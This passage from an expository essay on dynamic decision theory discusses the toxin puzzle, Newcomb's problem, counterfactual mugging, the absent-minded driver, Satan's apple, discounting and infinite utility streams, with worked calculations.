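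The agent that halves the value of everything after today is not a single expected-utility maximiser over time. A utility function for whole histories must rank "15 on day 3" above "10 on day 2" to match the agent's preferences on day 1, and below it to match those on day 2, so the agent maximises a different function each day. Strotz writes that "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals", and compares such a person to a family of brothers. The eldest divides the yearly income from an estate according to how much he cares about each of them. When he dies, the next brother takes over and has his own favourites. Each brother's standards determine a best division, but there is no obvious standard for judging what is best for the family as a whole.

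As a practical compromise, Strotz would let people bind themselves, provided that the arrangement did not begin for a couple of years. He would trust a man in the 1950s to weigh his interests in 1960 against those in 1970, because both dates are far enough away for the man to be impartial between them.

### Being paid to intend

This kind of conflict can arise even when the agent's tastes stay the same. In *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983), the philosopher Gregory Kavka imagines that a billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a certain toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you very ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A machine will read your intentions at midnight, and if you intend to drink the toxin, the money will be in your account by morning. You don't have to drink the toxin to keep the money. The rules forbid tricks such as hypnosis or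 hiring somebody to punish you if you back out.

Suppose the million is worth 100 units to you and a day of illness is worth -1. Intending to drink the toxin and then drinking it is worth 99, and doing neither is worth 0. Intending to drink it and then not drinking it would be worth 100, but you can't plan this, because you can't intend to drink something while expecting not to drink it.

By the afternoon, the billionaire has either paid you or not, and either way you are better off by 1 unit if you don't drink. If you choose step by step, you won't drink. You know this tonight, so you can't form the intention to drink, and you end up with 0 although a plan worth 99 was available. The proof for finite trees does not apply here, because the payment depends on what you plan to do in the afternoon, not only on what you do.

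Kavka concluded that intending to do something depends on having reasons to do it. A million dollars is an excellent reason to intend to drink the toxin but no reason to drink it, so it cannot produce the intention in someone who sees the situation clearly. On this view, you fail to get the money without choosing irrationally at any point.

David Gauthier, a philosopher who had long argued that it can be rational to keep costly agreements, disagreed. He thought an agent should compare whole courses of action. Intending to drink and drinking is better than doing neither, so you should adopt that course and then carry it out. Even as you swallow the toxin, you are 99 units better off than if you had never adopted the plan. His opponents reply that this gives you no reason to drink in the afternoon, because you will keep the 100 units even if you pour the toxin away.

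### Acting against a predictor

The billionaire's machine reads a present intention. Similar difficulties arise when someone can predict what a person will do. The best-known example is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. You can take a closed box alone, or take both it and a box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if she expected you to take only that one, and has left it empty if she expected you to take both.

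Two versions of expected utility theory recommend different choices here. Evidential decision theory treats an act as evidence about the world. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, someone who takes one box can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and someone who takes both can expect only $11,000. Causal decision theory considers only an act's effects. Taking the second box cannot change what is in the first, so it adds $1,000 whatever the predictor has done, and the theory recommends taking both.

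The discussion had mostly concerned single choices until Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, extended both theories to agents that act and observe by turns. They give the agent a fixed last day, because an agent that always looks a set number of steps ahead keeps bringing new consequences into view and may revise its plans. The world contains a hidden state s, such as the contents of the closed box. Let h be everything the agent has done and seen so far, a its next act, and π its policy from now on, including a. There are then three ways to calculate the probability of the next observation e, in each case summing over the possible hidden states:

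- Causal theory uses P(s | h) × P(e | s, h, a). The next act affects what happens, but it is not evidence about the hidden state.
- Evidential theory based on acts uses P(s | h, a) × P(e | s, h, a). The agent also treats its next act as evidence about the hidden state.
- Evidential theory based on policies uses P(s | h, π) × P(e | s, h, π). The agent treats as evidence everything that it would do later, including in situations that may never arise.

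Causal decision theory has only one version, because Everitt and colleagues prove that fixing the whole policy gives the same probabilities for the next observation as fixing only the next act. A later act cannot cause an earlier event and, in this theory, does not count as evidence of one.

The two evidential versions lead to different choices in a problem about a parasite. People who have the parasite feel unwell and are more likely to stroke kittens, but stroking a kitten does not cause the infection. An agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it, or it can skip the doctor and perhaps meet a kitten. An agent using the policy version notes that it would not stroke the kitten, concludes that it is probably healthy, and skips the doctor. An agent using the act version cannot draw that conclusion until it has a kitten in front of it, so it sees the doctor.

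Everitt and colleagues also described two variants of Newcomb's problem. In one, the agent can first pay $300,000 for a contract that fines it $2,000 if it takes both boxes. In the other, it can look inside the closed box before choosing.

| Problem | Causal | Evidential, next act | Evidential, whole policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb | Takes both boxes | Takes one | Takes one |
| Newcomb with a contract | Signs, takes one | Doesn't sign, takes one | Doesn't sign, takes one |
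| Newcomb with a look | Doesn't care about looking, takes both | Doesn't look, takes one | Doesn't look, takes one |
| Parasite and doctor | Sees the doctor, strokes the kitten | Sees the doctor, leaves the kitten alone | Skips the doctor, leaves the kitten alone |

The causal agent signs the contract only if it can do so before the prediction. The fine makes taking one box the better choice later, so the predictor puts in the million, and the agent ends up with about $700,000 instead of $1,000. It would prefer to follow the plan "take one box" without paying for a contract, but it knows that without one it would take both. Evidential agents have a similar problem with looking inside the closed box. Looking would do no harm if they then took only that box, whatever it contained. But they would take both boxes once they had seen the contents, and the predictor knows this, so they refuse free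 information. The paper concludes that neither theory is satisfactory, since causal agents do badly in Newcomb's problem and evidential agents avoid kittens that would do them no harm.

A causal agent can even lose money by correcting a choice it has just made. In a comment on Schwarz's *More on dynamic consistency in CDT* (causal decision theory), a reader named Dmitri describes three boxes, A, B and C, arranged in a circle. The agent picks one and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one in the circle. A reliable predictor has put nothing in the box she expects the agent to end up with, $100 in the next one, and a bill charging the agent $100 in the one after that.

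Suppose the agent has picked A and thinks it will keep A with probability x. With that probability, A is empty and B holds $100. Otherwise A holds the bill and B is empty. Keeping A is worth 100x − 100 and swapping is worth 100x − 60. Swapping is better by $40 whatever x is, so the agent pays to swap. If the predictor was right, it ends up with an empty box and has lost $60. It could have avoided the loss by picking that box first and keeping it, but the same reasoning would have led it to pay for another swap. Schwarz replies that no plan here is stable enough for a causal agent to choose, so it should stay undecided or toss a coin, but he admits that the case is worrying.

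His own example shows that an agent can also do better by choosing one step at a time. A closed box contains $100 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and a second box is always empty. The agent can take one box, take both, or let a coin decide, and the predictor can foresee everything except the result of the coin. After choosing, but before the closed box is opened, the agent must bet on whether she correctly foresaw how many boxes it would take. Betting that she did wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that she did not wins $75 or loses $25.

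Suppose the agent tries to settle on a whole plan. If it plans to take one box and bet that the predictor was right, it expects $125. But it must then believe that the closed box is full and that she predicted one box, in which case taking both boxes and betting against her would yield $175, so it can't settle on that plan. Plans to take both boxes are unstable for a similar reason. The only stable plan is to toss the coin and bet that she was wrong, which is worth $75 on average. If the agent instead makes the two choices separately, then, on the version of causal theory that Schwarz finds attractive, it takes one box, bets that she was right and gets $125.

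Schwarz explains that the predictor offers better options to an agent that lacks control over both choices at once. He also considers a more permissive causal theory, on which an agent may choose any act that is still best once it has decided to do it. An agent that follows this theory can carry out every plan it could rationally choose, except in some unusual cases where it doesn't know which of several equally good acts it would do later. Whether an agent's best plan agrees with its later choices therefore depends partly on which version of expected utility theory it follows.

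### The counterfactual mugging

None of these theories would recommend paying in another puzzle, counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov described in 2009. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she asks you for $100. If it lands heads, she gives you $10,000, but only if she predicts that you would have paid on tails. She explains all this to you after the coin has landed tails.

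Before the toss, the plan to pay on tails is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, and the plan to refuse is worth nothing. If you could sign a binding agreement to pay on tails at that point, you should. But after tails, paying costs you $100, and it neither causes you to have more money nor gives you evidence that you do. In all three theories that Everitt and colleagues describe, the value of an action depends on what the agent has already seen, so you should refuse under each of them.

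You could say that step-by-step maximisation is not to blame for the loss, which arises only because you had no chance to bind yourself. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne defended standard decision theory in this way in 2004, arguing that a disaster does not count against a rule if the rule leads agents to it only when they cannot bind themselves. Christopher Meacham examined this defence in *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010) and suggested that we should reject it. The defence has surprising implications for other disputes, such as the one over Newcomb's problem. A causal agent who could bind itself before the prediction would bind itself to take one box, and would get the million. So if the defence is sound, the fact that causal agents usually leave with only $1,000 is no objection to causal theory, even though critics have treated it as the main one.

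He also considers decision rules that do not require binding. An agent who follows such a rule asks what it would have wanted to bind itself to do, given the beliefs and values it had at the beginning, and then does that. In effect, it chooses a policy for life and acts on it each time. Updateless decision theory, which members of the internet forum LessWrong developed at around the same time, uses a similar idea. Under both approaches, you pay the $100 because you would have chosen the policy of paying before the toss. The agent's individual choices now agree with its best plan, since it makes every choice by following that plan. Everitt and colleagues mention updateless decision theory as a recent attempt to treat agents more fully as part of the world they act in, and note that nobody had yet managed to formalise it explicitly.

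The objection is that this agent ignores something it knows. The figure of $4,950 includes a half chance of heads, but by the time the agent has to choose, it knows that the coin landed tails. It would be giving up $100 for a possibility that did not come about, and only the predictor would actually gain. A defender can answer that people who refuse will, on average, be poorer than people who pay. This is true across a large group who face the toss, but everyone in the group who has seen tails is $100 richer for refusing.

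An agent that chooses by its initial beliefs may also have to act on them after learning that they were wrong. Suppose you once thought that the chance of such a predictor keeping her word on heads was less than 1%, and have since found that she is honest. By your initial beliefs, the paying policy had negative expected value, since a chance below 1% of receiving $10,000 on heads is worth less than the $100 you would pay on tails. You should therefore refuse to pay, unless the policy may take account of her honesty. If it may, we need to explain why you should take account of what you learned about her but not what you learned about the coin. The natural answer is that her payment on heads depends on what you would do after tails, while her honesty does not. A theory of policy choice must be able to identify such dependences even when the problem does not state them.

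### The absent-minded driver

Memory loss produces a conflict between the best plan and what the agent later wants to do, even without predictors or changing tastes. In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) imagine a man in a bar planning his drive home along a motorway. Leaving at the first junction takes him to a disastrous neighbourhood (payoff 0), leaving at the second takes him home (payoff 4), and passing both means spending the night at a motel (payoff 1). The junctions look the same, and when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed another.

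If he can't choose at random, he has just two plans. Always leaving gets him 0 and always continuing gets him 1, so he should continue. When he reaches a junction, he remembers that plan and concludes that he is equally likely to be at either junction. Leaving now seems to be worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, more than the 1 he gets by continuing. But if he would leave at any junction he comes to, this must be the first, and he should continue.

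Randomising allows him to do better. Let p be the probability that he continues at any junction. He leaves at the second with probability p(1 − p) and passes both with probability p². The value of the plan is

V(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

This rises while 4 − 6p is positive, so it is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 8/3 − 4/3 = 4/3.

He now reaches a junction. Let α be his probability that it is the first. With p = 2/3, he would reach the first junction on every trip and the second on two trips out of three, so of all the junctions he reaches, 1/(1 + 2/3) = 3/5 are first junctions. Suppose he reconsiders p for this junction and any later one. If he is at the first, his prospects are V(p), and if he is at the second they are 4(1 − p) + p, or 4 − 3p. In total he expects

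α(4p − 3p²) + (1 − α)(4 − 3p)

The slope of this expression is α(4 − 6p) − 3(1 − α), which is zero when p = (7α − 3)/(6α). For α = 3/5, that gives p = 1.2/3.6 = 1/3. By this calculation he should halve his probability of continuing, which raises his expected payoff from 1.6 to 1.8. But if he used p = 1/3 at both junctions, the plan would be worth only 4/3 − 1/3 = 1.

He could repeat the exercise. With p = 1/3, he should put the probability that he is at the first junction at 3/4, and his best choice of p becomes 1/2. The only value that recalculating leaves unchanged is p = 4/9, which makes α equal to 9/13. That plan is worth 32/27, or about 1.19, so a driver who insisted on a plan he would never want to revise would get less than the 4/3.

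One possible diagnosis comes from a LessWrong discussion of a post by Wei Dai, also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*. If α varies with p, so that α = 1/(1 + p), the driver's expected payoff at a junction becomes (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p), and the numerator is twice V(p). As one commenter points out, the calculation counts a trip twice if he reaches both junctions, though the trip pays off only once. The result might be the right guide for a driver who is offered a separate bet at every junction, but it is the wrong quantity for choosing how to drive.

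The reply by Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, is that the driver must consider different things when planning and when acting, but that the two stages are not inconsistent. In their view, the recalculation gives him a power he doesn't have. At one junction he can decide what to do there, but he cannot decide what he does at the other, where he isn't. He should therefore hold his behaviour at the other junction fixed at p = 2/3 and ask whether he can gain by acting differently here:

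- Leaving is worth 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6.
- If he continues from the first junction, he leaves at the second with probability 1/3 and passes it with probability 2/3, which is worth 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2. If he continues from the second he gets 1. Continuing is therefore worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6.

The two are equal, so he has no reason to depart from the plan of continuing with probability 2/3. Piccione and Rubinstein give the same calculation in their original paper and prove that every optimal plan passes this test. They credit conversations with Aumann and Roger Myerson for help with this. In *The Forgetful Passenger* (1997), Aumann, Hart and Perry also call the agreement between the planning and action stages a general phenomenon.

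However, a plan can pass this test without being the best. Suppose a person must choose left or right twice, and will have forgotten the first choice by the time of the second. Two rights are worth 2, two lefts are worth 1, and a mixture is worth nothing. Someone who plans to go left both times can't gain by changing either choice alone, so this inferior plan passes. An agent who considers changing only the present act may therefore follow a plan that is far from the best.

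In their response to the discussion, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein grant that it is plausible for the driver to take his other choice as fixed, but they see no compelling reason to make this the only possible assumption. The driver knows that the same circumstances may occur again, so he could take a decision to leave now as evidence about what he would do at the next junction. The assumption fits better with an older interpretation, which they attribute to John Isbell, in which an agent with a poor memory is an organisation whose members share a goal but cannot communicate. One member clearly cannot change what another will do, whereas a single driver who changes his mind might well change it at both junctions.

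Piccione and Rubinstein also insist on the version without a coin, which Aumann, Hart and Perry had thought less interesting. They remark that nothing in the description of rationality guarantees that people have a randomising device at hand. In this version, the driver's judgement at a junction conflicts with his plan even if he holds his choice at the other junction fixed. If he always continues, leaving at this junction alone seems to be worth 2 instead of 1. If he always leaves, he must be at the first junction, and continuing would be worth 4. He would therefore want to depart from either plan, even though always continuing is the best plan he can make at the bar.

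Their first paper traces the difficulty back to Savage. In his theory, a state of the world must not depend on what the agent does, but whether the driver is at the second junction depends on what he did at the first. They call commitment to the original plan "obviously the normative rule of behavior", but say they have no firm view on how to resolve the paradox. Dai proposes that the driver remember the best plan, or work it out again, and carry it out at each junction. This works with or without a coin, because the driver never asks whether he could gain by departing from the plan. Dai suspects that the economists passed over this answer partly because it doesn't use the probability of being at the first junction, which seems as though it should matter to a driver wondering which junction he is at.

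## Endless choices and plans with no best member, from the 1960s

An agent whose choices never end may have no best plan, unlike the absent-minded driver, who had one but wanted to depart from it when he reached a junction.

### Waiting for a better day

Suppose an agent can stop on any day. Stopping on day n gives 1 − 1/n units of utility, and never stopping gives 0. Day 2 gives ½, day 10 gives 0.9 and day 100 gives 0.99. Waiting from day n to day n + 1 gains 1/n − 1/(n + 1), so stopping on any given day is worse than stopping a day later. The plans' values come as close to 1 as you like, but none reaches it, so no plan is at least as good as every other. Choosing the day at random doesn't help, because an average of numbers below 1 is also below 1.

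The philosopher John Pollock published a well-known example in 1983, which Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) reprints. Most fine wine improves for some years and then goes bad, but a bottle of EverBetter Wine goes on improving for ever. Whatever day its owner picks for drinking it, a later day would have been better, and an owner who always waits never tastes it. (Pollock later rejected optimal plans for more general reasons.)

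In the waiting example, a step-by-step maximiser's choice depends on what it expects itself to do later. If it expects on day 10 to stop on day 11, it waits. If on day 11 it expects to stop on day 12, it waits again. An agent that carries on like this never stops, and its prediction is wrong every day. But if it expects on day 10 that it will wait for ever unless it stops now, waiting is worth 0 and stopping is worth 0.9, so it stops.

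No pattern of behaviour allows the agent to predict itself correctly and still maximise every day. Such a pattern could not include two days on which the agent would stop, because on the earlier day it would do better to wait for the later one. So from some day on the agent would always wait, and on any of those days it would do better to stop at once than never to stop. Folding back normally settles what the agent will do later, but it can't be used here because it has to start from a last choice and there isn't one.

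In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (2003, final version 2004), Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne describe a man in Purgatory. God offers him two days in Heaven if he first spends a day in Hell, and repeats the offer every time he comes out of Hell. Heaven is as pleasant as Hell is unpleasant, so he always accepts and spends eternity in Hell. They say his mistake is to judge each offer without considering which later offers he will accept.

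If the waiting agent has a last day, it has a best plan, which is to wait for that day. The forum post *An optimal stopping paradox* points out that this doesn't give a reasonable waiting time for an endless life, because the best day is the last one however long the life is. As the life gets longer, the value of the best plan approaches 1, but the plan gets closer to waiting for ever, which is worth 0.

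### Satan's Apple

In another problem from the same paper, an agent can predict all her later choices correctly and still end up with a terrible outcome. Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces, and he offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that he gets through them all. Eating finitely many pieces has no penalty, but if she eats infinitely many she must leave the Garden of Eden. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) makes the pieces half of the apple, then a quarter, then an eighth and so on. Each piece is worth its size to Eve, and expulsion lowers her utility by 10. Eating only the first n pieces is therefore worth 1 − 1/2ⁿ, and eating them all is worth 1 − 10 = −9.

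Eve does better to take any given piece, whatever she does about the rest. If she takes only finitely many of the others, taking this one gives her more apple and she can still stay. If she takes infinitely many of the others, she will have to leave whether or not she takes this one, so she may as well have the extra apple. But if she takes every piece, she ends up with −9.

Arntzenius and colleagues first suppose that Eve chooses the whole set of pieces at once. The argument for taking each piece then fails, which they explain by comparing her choice with choosing an outfit. If your green trousers go better than any other pair with whatever else you might wear, and you have finitely many outfits, the best outfit includes the green trousers. This reasoning assumes that there is a best outfit. Eve has no best set of pieces, because she can improve any finite set by adding one more. She therefore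 has no reason to choose a set merely because it contains the better option for every piece.

If Eve chooses one piece at a time, the outcome depends on whether she can irrevocably bind her later choices. If she can, she might commit to taking only the first million pieces, which keeps her in the garden, although committing to a million and one would have been slightly better. Without that power, resolving to stop after a million doesn't help, because taking the next piece will again be better than refusing it.

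She might believe that her present choice influences the later ones. If taking the first piece would lead her to take all the rest, and refusing it would lead her to refuse them all, she should refuse. But this argument requires the influence to be extremely reliable. If, after refusing, she still had a one-in-ten-million chance of taking each later piece, independently of the others, she would be certain to take infinitely many.

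Now suppose that Eve knows her present choice has no influence on later ones. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that rationality requires her to take every piece, even though she can foresee the result. To make this easier to accept, they replace her with infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece. Adviser 37 wants the best for Eve and cannot affect what the others do, so he recommends taking piece 37. Arntzenius and colleagues deny that rationality places any further requirements on a series of choices as a whole. They argue that people decide one thing at a time, and that decision theory gives no grounds for criticising someone whose individual decisions are all rational. In their view, Eve's inability to bind herself is unfortunate but not irrational.

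This also affects Dutch book arguments, which are meant to show that people are irrational because they would accept a series of bets that is certain to lose money. If Eve can be perfectly rational and still certain to lose, a sure loss does not prove irrationality. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that Dutch book arguments have no force when they involve infinitely many bets.

Meacham objects that an Eve who can bind herself faces a different problem from an Eve who cannot, so saying that she would have been all right with more options only describes some other situation. He grants that we can't blame a decision rule for a disaster that no rule could have avoided, but some rules do avoid this one. If Eve does what she would have bound herself to do at the start, she may stop after some finite number of pieces. McClennen's resolute choice requires her to stop if she has already planned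 to. Causal decision theory recommends against itself here, because by its own standards it is much better to behave like someone who takes exactly 100 pieces than like someone who follows the theory.

The comparison with advisers is less persuasive for a single person. Adviser 37 can't change what happens in the other cubicles, but it is harder to believe that Eve has no influence over what she does half a minute later. If she has some, Arntzenius and colleagues' harshest verdict doesn't apply to her, and if she has none, she is more like a committee than an ordinary agent. The same doubt arose about the absent-minded driver, who had to decide whether to treat his choice at the other junction as fixed.

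*Paradoxes and infinity*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, questions whether infinite cases of this kind should have any practical implications. One could exclude them from decision theory, but Arntzenius and colleagues consider this a last resort, because banning infinitely many options or unlimited utilities would be ad hoc.

Step-by-step maximisation can fail in an endless series of choices even when there is a best plan. Arntzenius and colleagues imagine Fred, who must say "0" or "1" on each of infinitely many occasions and wins a large prize if he says "1" infinitely often. Always saying "1" is a best plan. But no single answer affects whether he wins, so either answer maximises expected utility each time, and he may say "0" every time and win nothing. In a finite tree, such ties are harmless.

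An endless series of choices can also end badly without a penalty. In *An Infinite Decision Puzzle*, Barrett and Arntzenius describe an agent who takes the greatest possible profit on each of infinitely many transactions and ends up worse off than one who takes the least. In the version that Arntzenius and colleagues retell, a bank repeatedly gives a man ten numbered roubles and makes him burn the lowest-numbered rouble he has. He gains nine roubles each time but ends up with none, because he burns rouble 1 in the first transaction, rouble 2 in the second, and so on through all the numbers.

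### Double or nothing

Suppose an agent can stake everything it has on a bet that doubles the stake with probability 0.51 and otherwise loses it. The agent can repeat the bet as long as it has anything left. If its utility is proportional to its holdings, each round multiplies its expected utility by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02. In the table, the agent starts with holdings of 1.

| Rounds | Expected value | Chance of having anything left | Holdings if it does |
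|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 51% | 2 |
| 10 | 1.22 | 0.12% | 1,024 |
| 100 | 7.2 | about 6 in 10³⁰ | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

If the hundredth round is the last, the agent has a best plan, which is to bet every time. Betting in the last round multiplies whatever it has by 1.02 in expectation, so it should bet then. Knowing this, it should also bet in the round before, and so on back to the first. An agent that maximises expected utility at each step will carry out this plan. The plan leads almost certainly to ruin, which may be a reason to object to maximising expected utility or to this agent's utilities, but it is still the plan with the highest expected utility.

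If there is no last round, betting n times and then stopping is worth 1.02ⁿ, which grows without limit, so no plan of this kind is best. Betting for ever is worth nothing, because the chance of surviving n rounds, 0.51ⁿ, shrinks towards zero and the agent is certain to lose everything eventually.

An agent whose utility has an upper limit would have a best plan. If having nothing has utility 0, the bet is attractive only when doubling the agent's holdings multiplies its utility by more than 1/0.51, or about 1.96, and the limit prevents this from happening at every doubling. The value of a plan to bet n times is at most the upper limit multiplied by 0.51ⁿ. This shrinks towards zero as n grows, so some number of rounds, possibly none, is best.

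Many theorists have required rational agents to have such a ceiling on utility, but Arntzenius and colleagues would rather not. They describe a man, Methuselah, who says he would prefer any nonzero chance of living longer, however small, to a dollar for certain, if it offered enough extra years. His preferences seem coherent, but no utility function with a ceiling can represent them.

### Conditions that restore a best plan

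A ceiling on value does not guarantee a best plan, since the waiting example has no best plan even though none is worth more than 1. In 1965 the statistician David Blackwell published what became the standard treatment of endless decision problems in which later rewards count for less. In its simplest form, the agent is always in one of finitely many states. Each day it chooses one of finitely many acts, receives a reward, and moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on its present state and act. A reward t days away counts for βᵗ of its full value, where β, the discount factor, is below 1. There is a largest possible reward because there are finitely many states and acts, and under these conditions a best plan exists.

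The proof needs a substitute for folding back, since there is no last day to start from. Let V be any guess at how much each state is worth. We can revise it by looking one day ahead. Let T(V) be the new guess, which gives each state s the value

T(V)(s) = the largest, over the available acts a, of r(s, a) + β·Σ P(s′ | s, a)·V(s′)

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward, and the sum is the average value of the next state s′ according to the guess. If two guesses differ by at most d in any state, they differ by at most βd after we revise both. The immediate rewards are the same, the averages differ by at most d, discounting reduces that to βd, and choosing the largest total can't widen the gap. If we keep revising, all guesses therefore converge on a single one, V*, which further revision leaves unchanged. Mathematicians call an operation that shrinks distances this way a contraction.

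Suppose that in every state the agent chooses an act that gives the largest total when V* is the guess. Such an act always exists when there are finitely many acts. If the agent does this for n days and then receives V* for the state it has reached, the result is worth exactly V* at the start, and no other choices over those n days would be worth more. Whatever comes after n days is worth at most a fixed number times βⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows. For example, if β is 0.9 and no reward is larger than 1, everything after the first hundred days is worth at most about 0.0003. So choosing this way for ever is worth V*, and no plan is worth more.

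The argument also works with infinitely many states, provided that the rewards are bounded and each state offers finitely many acts. The waiting example meets both conditions, so it has a best plan once rewards are discounted. With β = 0.9, stopping on day n is worth 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ × (1 − 1/n) on day 1. This is 0.540 for day 3, 0.547 for day 4 and 0.525 for day 5, and it keeps falling after that. The best plan is to stop on day 4, and when day 4 arrives the agent still prefers to stop.

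Discounting may not guarantee a best plan if rewards have no limit. If the agent in the doubling bet discounts by a factor of 0.99 each round, each bet still multiplies its expected value by 1.02 × 0.99 = 1.0098, so there is no best plan.

A patient agent can also have a discount factor. Suppose it cares equally about all days but has a 10% chance of dying each night before it can collect anything. Its expected utility for stopping on day n is then the same 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ × (1 − 1/n), so it should also stop on day 4. A risk of death can therefore ensure that a best plan exists, even if no day is certain to be the last. A consequentialist who thinks that welfare matters equally whenever it occurs can discount for the risk that nobody will be around to benefit, but she can't discount further for lateness just to ensure that a best plan exists.

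### Settling for nearly the best

Someone who can't accept these conditions may settle for slightly less than the best. In *How to Gamble If You Must*, also published in 1965, Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage studied gamblers who choose a long series of bets. They compared each strategy with the least upper bound on what a gambler could achieve, whether or not any strategy achieved it. A plan is nearly optimal if its value falls short of that bound by no more than a chosen margin, ε. In the waiting example the bound is 1, so if ε is 0.01, stopping on day 100 or later is nearly optimal. Whenever the bound is finite, a nearly optimal plan exists for any ε above 0.

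Different plans can meet the standard without being equally good. Stopping on day 200 is better than stopping on day 100, though both qualify, and nothing in the problem determines the right margin. The agent must also apply the margin to its whole plan, because if it falls short by 0.01 at each of a hundred steps, it may fall short by 1 in total.

A more serious difficulty arises when the agent reaches day 100 and chooses again, because waiting is still better. Peter Vallentyne discusses a moral version in *Infinity in ethics* (2001), an entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy. One unit of good is available on the first day, two on the second, and so on. Each day an agent can either produce the available good, after which nobody can produce any more, or leave a larger amount for the next day. Under a theory that requires the best act, everyone must postpone, and no good is ever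 produced. A satisficing theory, which requires only that an act be good enough, permits the agent to produce the good once the amount is satisfactory. But it also permits waiting, since that makes an even larger amount possible. An agent can therefore wait for ever without doing anything impermissible.

Vallentyne thinks the only way out is probably to apply the standard to whole strategies. Always postponing produces nothing, so that strategy isn't good enough and the agent isn't permitted to follow it. But an act is then permissible because it belongs to a satisfactory strategy. An act-consequentialist judges the act itself by its consequences, so she can't adopt this solution without changing her theory.

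Near-optimality also gives no guidance when the values have no upper limit. Meacham suggests permitting any act worth at least 10ⁿ units in such cases, for some large n. Arntzenius and colleagues doubt that there is a non-arbitrary threshold. If God lets you choose any finite lifespan, and every extra year is worth as much as the last, they think we should stop asking which choice is rational and merely rank the choices. Asking for two years is better than one, and three is better still.

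### Comparing totals that never end

An agent who does not discount may face plans whose total values are all infinite. One plan might produce two units of good every day for ever and another only one, yet neither is better if we simply add up the units. According to Meacham, in *Too Much of a Good Thing*, Frank Ramsey first raised the problem in 1928, and serious discussion among economists began with Tjalling Koopmans in 1960 and Carl Christian von Weizsäcker in 1965.

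Overtaking criteria compare streams of value by their running totals. In the version that Vallentyne describes, one stream is at least as good as another if, from some time onwards, its running total is never lower. Two units a day is therefore better than one. A stream that starts badly can still be better if its total eventually exceeds the other's and stays higher.

But the ranking may now depend on the order in which the good things come. Vallentyne compares the stream 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 … with 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 …. From the second day on, the first stream's running total is always one unit ahead, so it counts as better. Yet both contain infinitely many ones and zeros, so rearranging the days can turn either into the other. Someone who thinks it makes no moral difference when people benefit must either give up that view for infinite rearrangements or give up the principle that adding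 value on some days and removing none makes things better.

Overtaking also leaves some streams unranked. The stream 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0 … has running totals of 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, 5 …, while 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2 … has running totals of 0, 2, 2, 4, 4, 6 …. The lead changes every day, so neither stream stays ahead. The criterion also gives no best plan for someone with a bottle of EverBetter Wine, because whichever day they plan to drink it, drinking it on any later day overtakes that plan.

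Meacham points out that even a complete ranking of outcomes is not enough to determine how to choose under risk. If outcome A is better than B, and B is better than C, the choice between B for certain and an even chance of A or C depends on how much better A is than B, and how much worse C is. He therefore compares acts by adding up the differences they make. Suppose there are infinitely many babies, each with candy and a utility of 2, and stealing from one of them lowers its utility to 1. Total utility is infinite with or without the theft, but the differences for each baby are 1, 0, 0, 0 …, which add up to 1 in favour of not stealing.

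This problem can arise in a single choice between two acts. Meacham notes that, according to many physical theories, there is a tiny but positive probability that a conscious being will form by chance in a given region during any stretch of time. If the universe also lasts for ever, as many cosmological theories suggest, there will almost certainly be infinitely many such beings. Anyone who gives these theories some credence has to compare outcomes with infinitely many lives, however few choices she has left.

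### Finitely many choices

Human beings make finitely many choices before they die. The waiting agent and the gambler each have a best plan if there is a last choice, and the problem in Satan's Apple arises only if the apple is cut into infinitely many pieces. But a decision tree with finitely many choices can still be infinite, because a single choice may have infinitely many options, as when God offers any finite lifespan, or a single chance event may have infinitely many possible results.

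Arntzenius and colleagues describe a case that combines the two. Someone will toss a coin until it lands tails, and Bill must decide all at once which of infinitely many bets to accept. Bet 1 pays $3 if the first tails comes on toss 1, and costs $1 if tails never comes. Bet 2 costs $4 if the first tails comes on toss 1 and pays $9 if it comes on toss 2. Bet 3 costs $10 if it comes on toss 2 and pays $21 if it comes on toss 3, and so on. The first three bets have expected values of $1.50, $0.25 and $0.125, and every later bet also has a positive expected value. But if Bill takes them all, he loses $1 whatever happens, because his winnings on one bet are always a dollar less than his loss on the next. Any finite set of bets is worth taking, and adding another always improves it, so there is no best set.

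The most familiar case with infinitely many results has only two options, to play or not to play. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* describes a game in which you win $2 if a coin first lands heads on the first flip, $4 if on the second, $8 if on the third, and so on. The expected winnings are ½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite. If your utility is proportional to money, maximising expected utility means paying any finite price to play. Adding a dollar to every prize leaves the expected utility infinite, so in a choice between the two games both count as best, although the second pays more however the coin lands.

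Sometimes there is no expected value at all. In the Pasadena game, which Harris Nover and Alan Hájek introduced in 2004, the prizes alternate between gains and losses. One way to set it up is to pay you 2 units if the decisive toss is the first, charge you 2 if it is the second, pay you 8/3 if it is the third, charge you 4 if it is the fourth, and so on. Multiplying by the probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on gives the alternating harmonic series:

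1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − …

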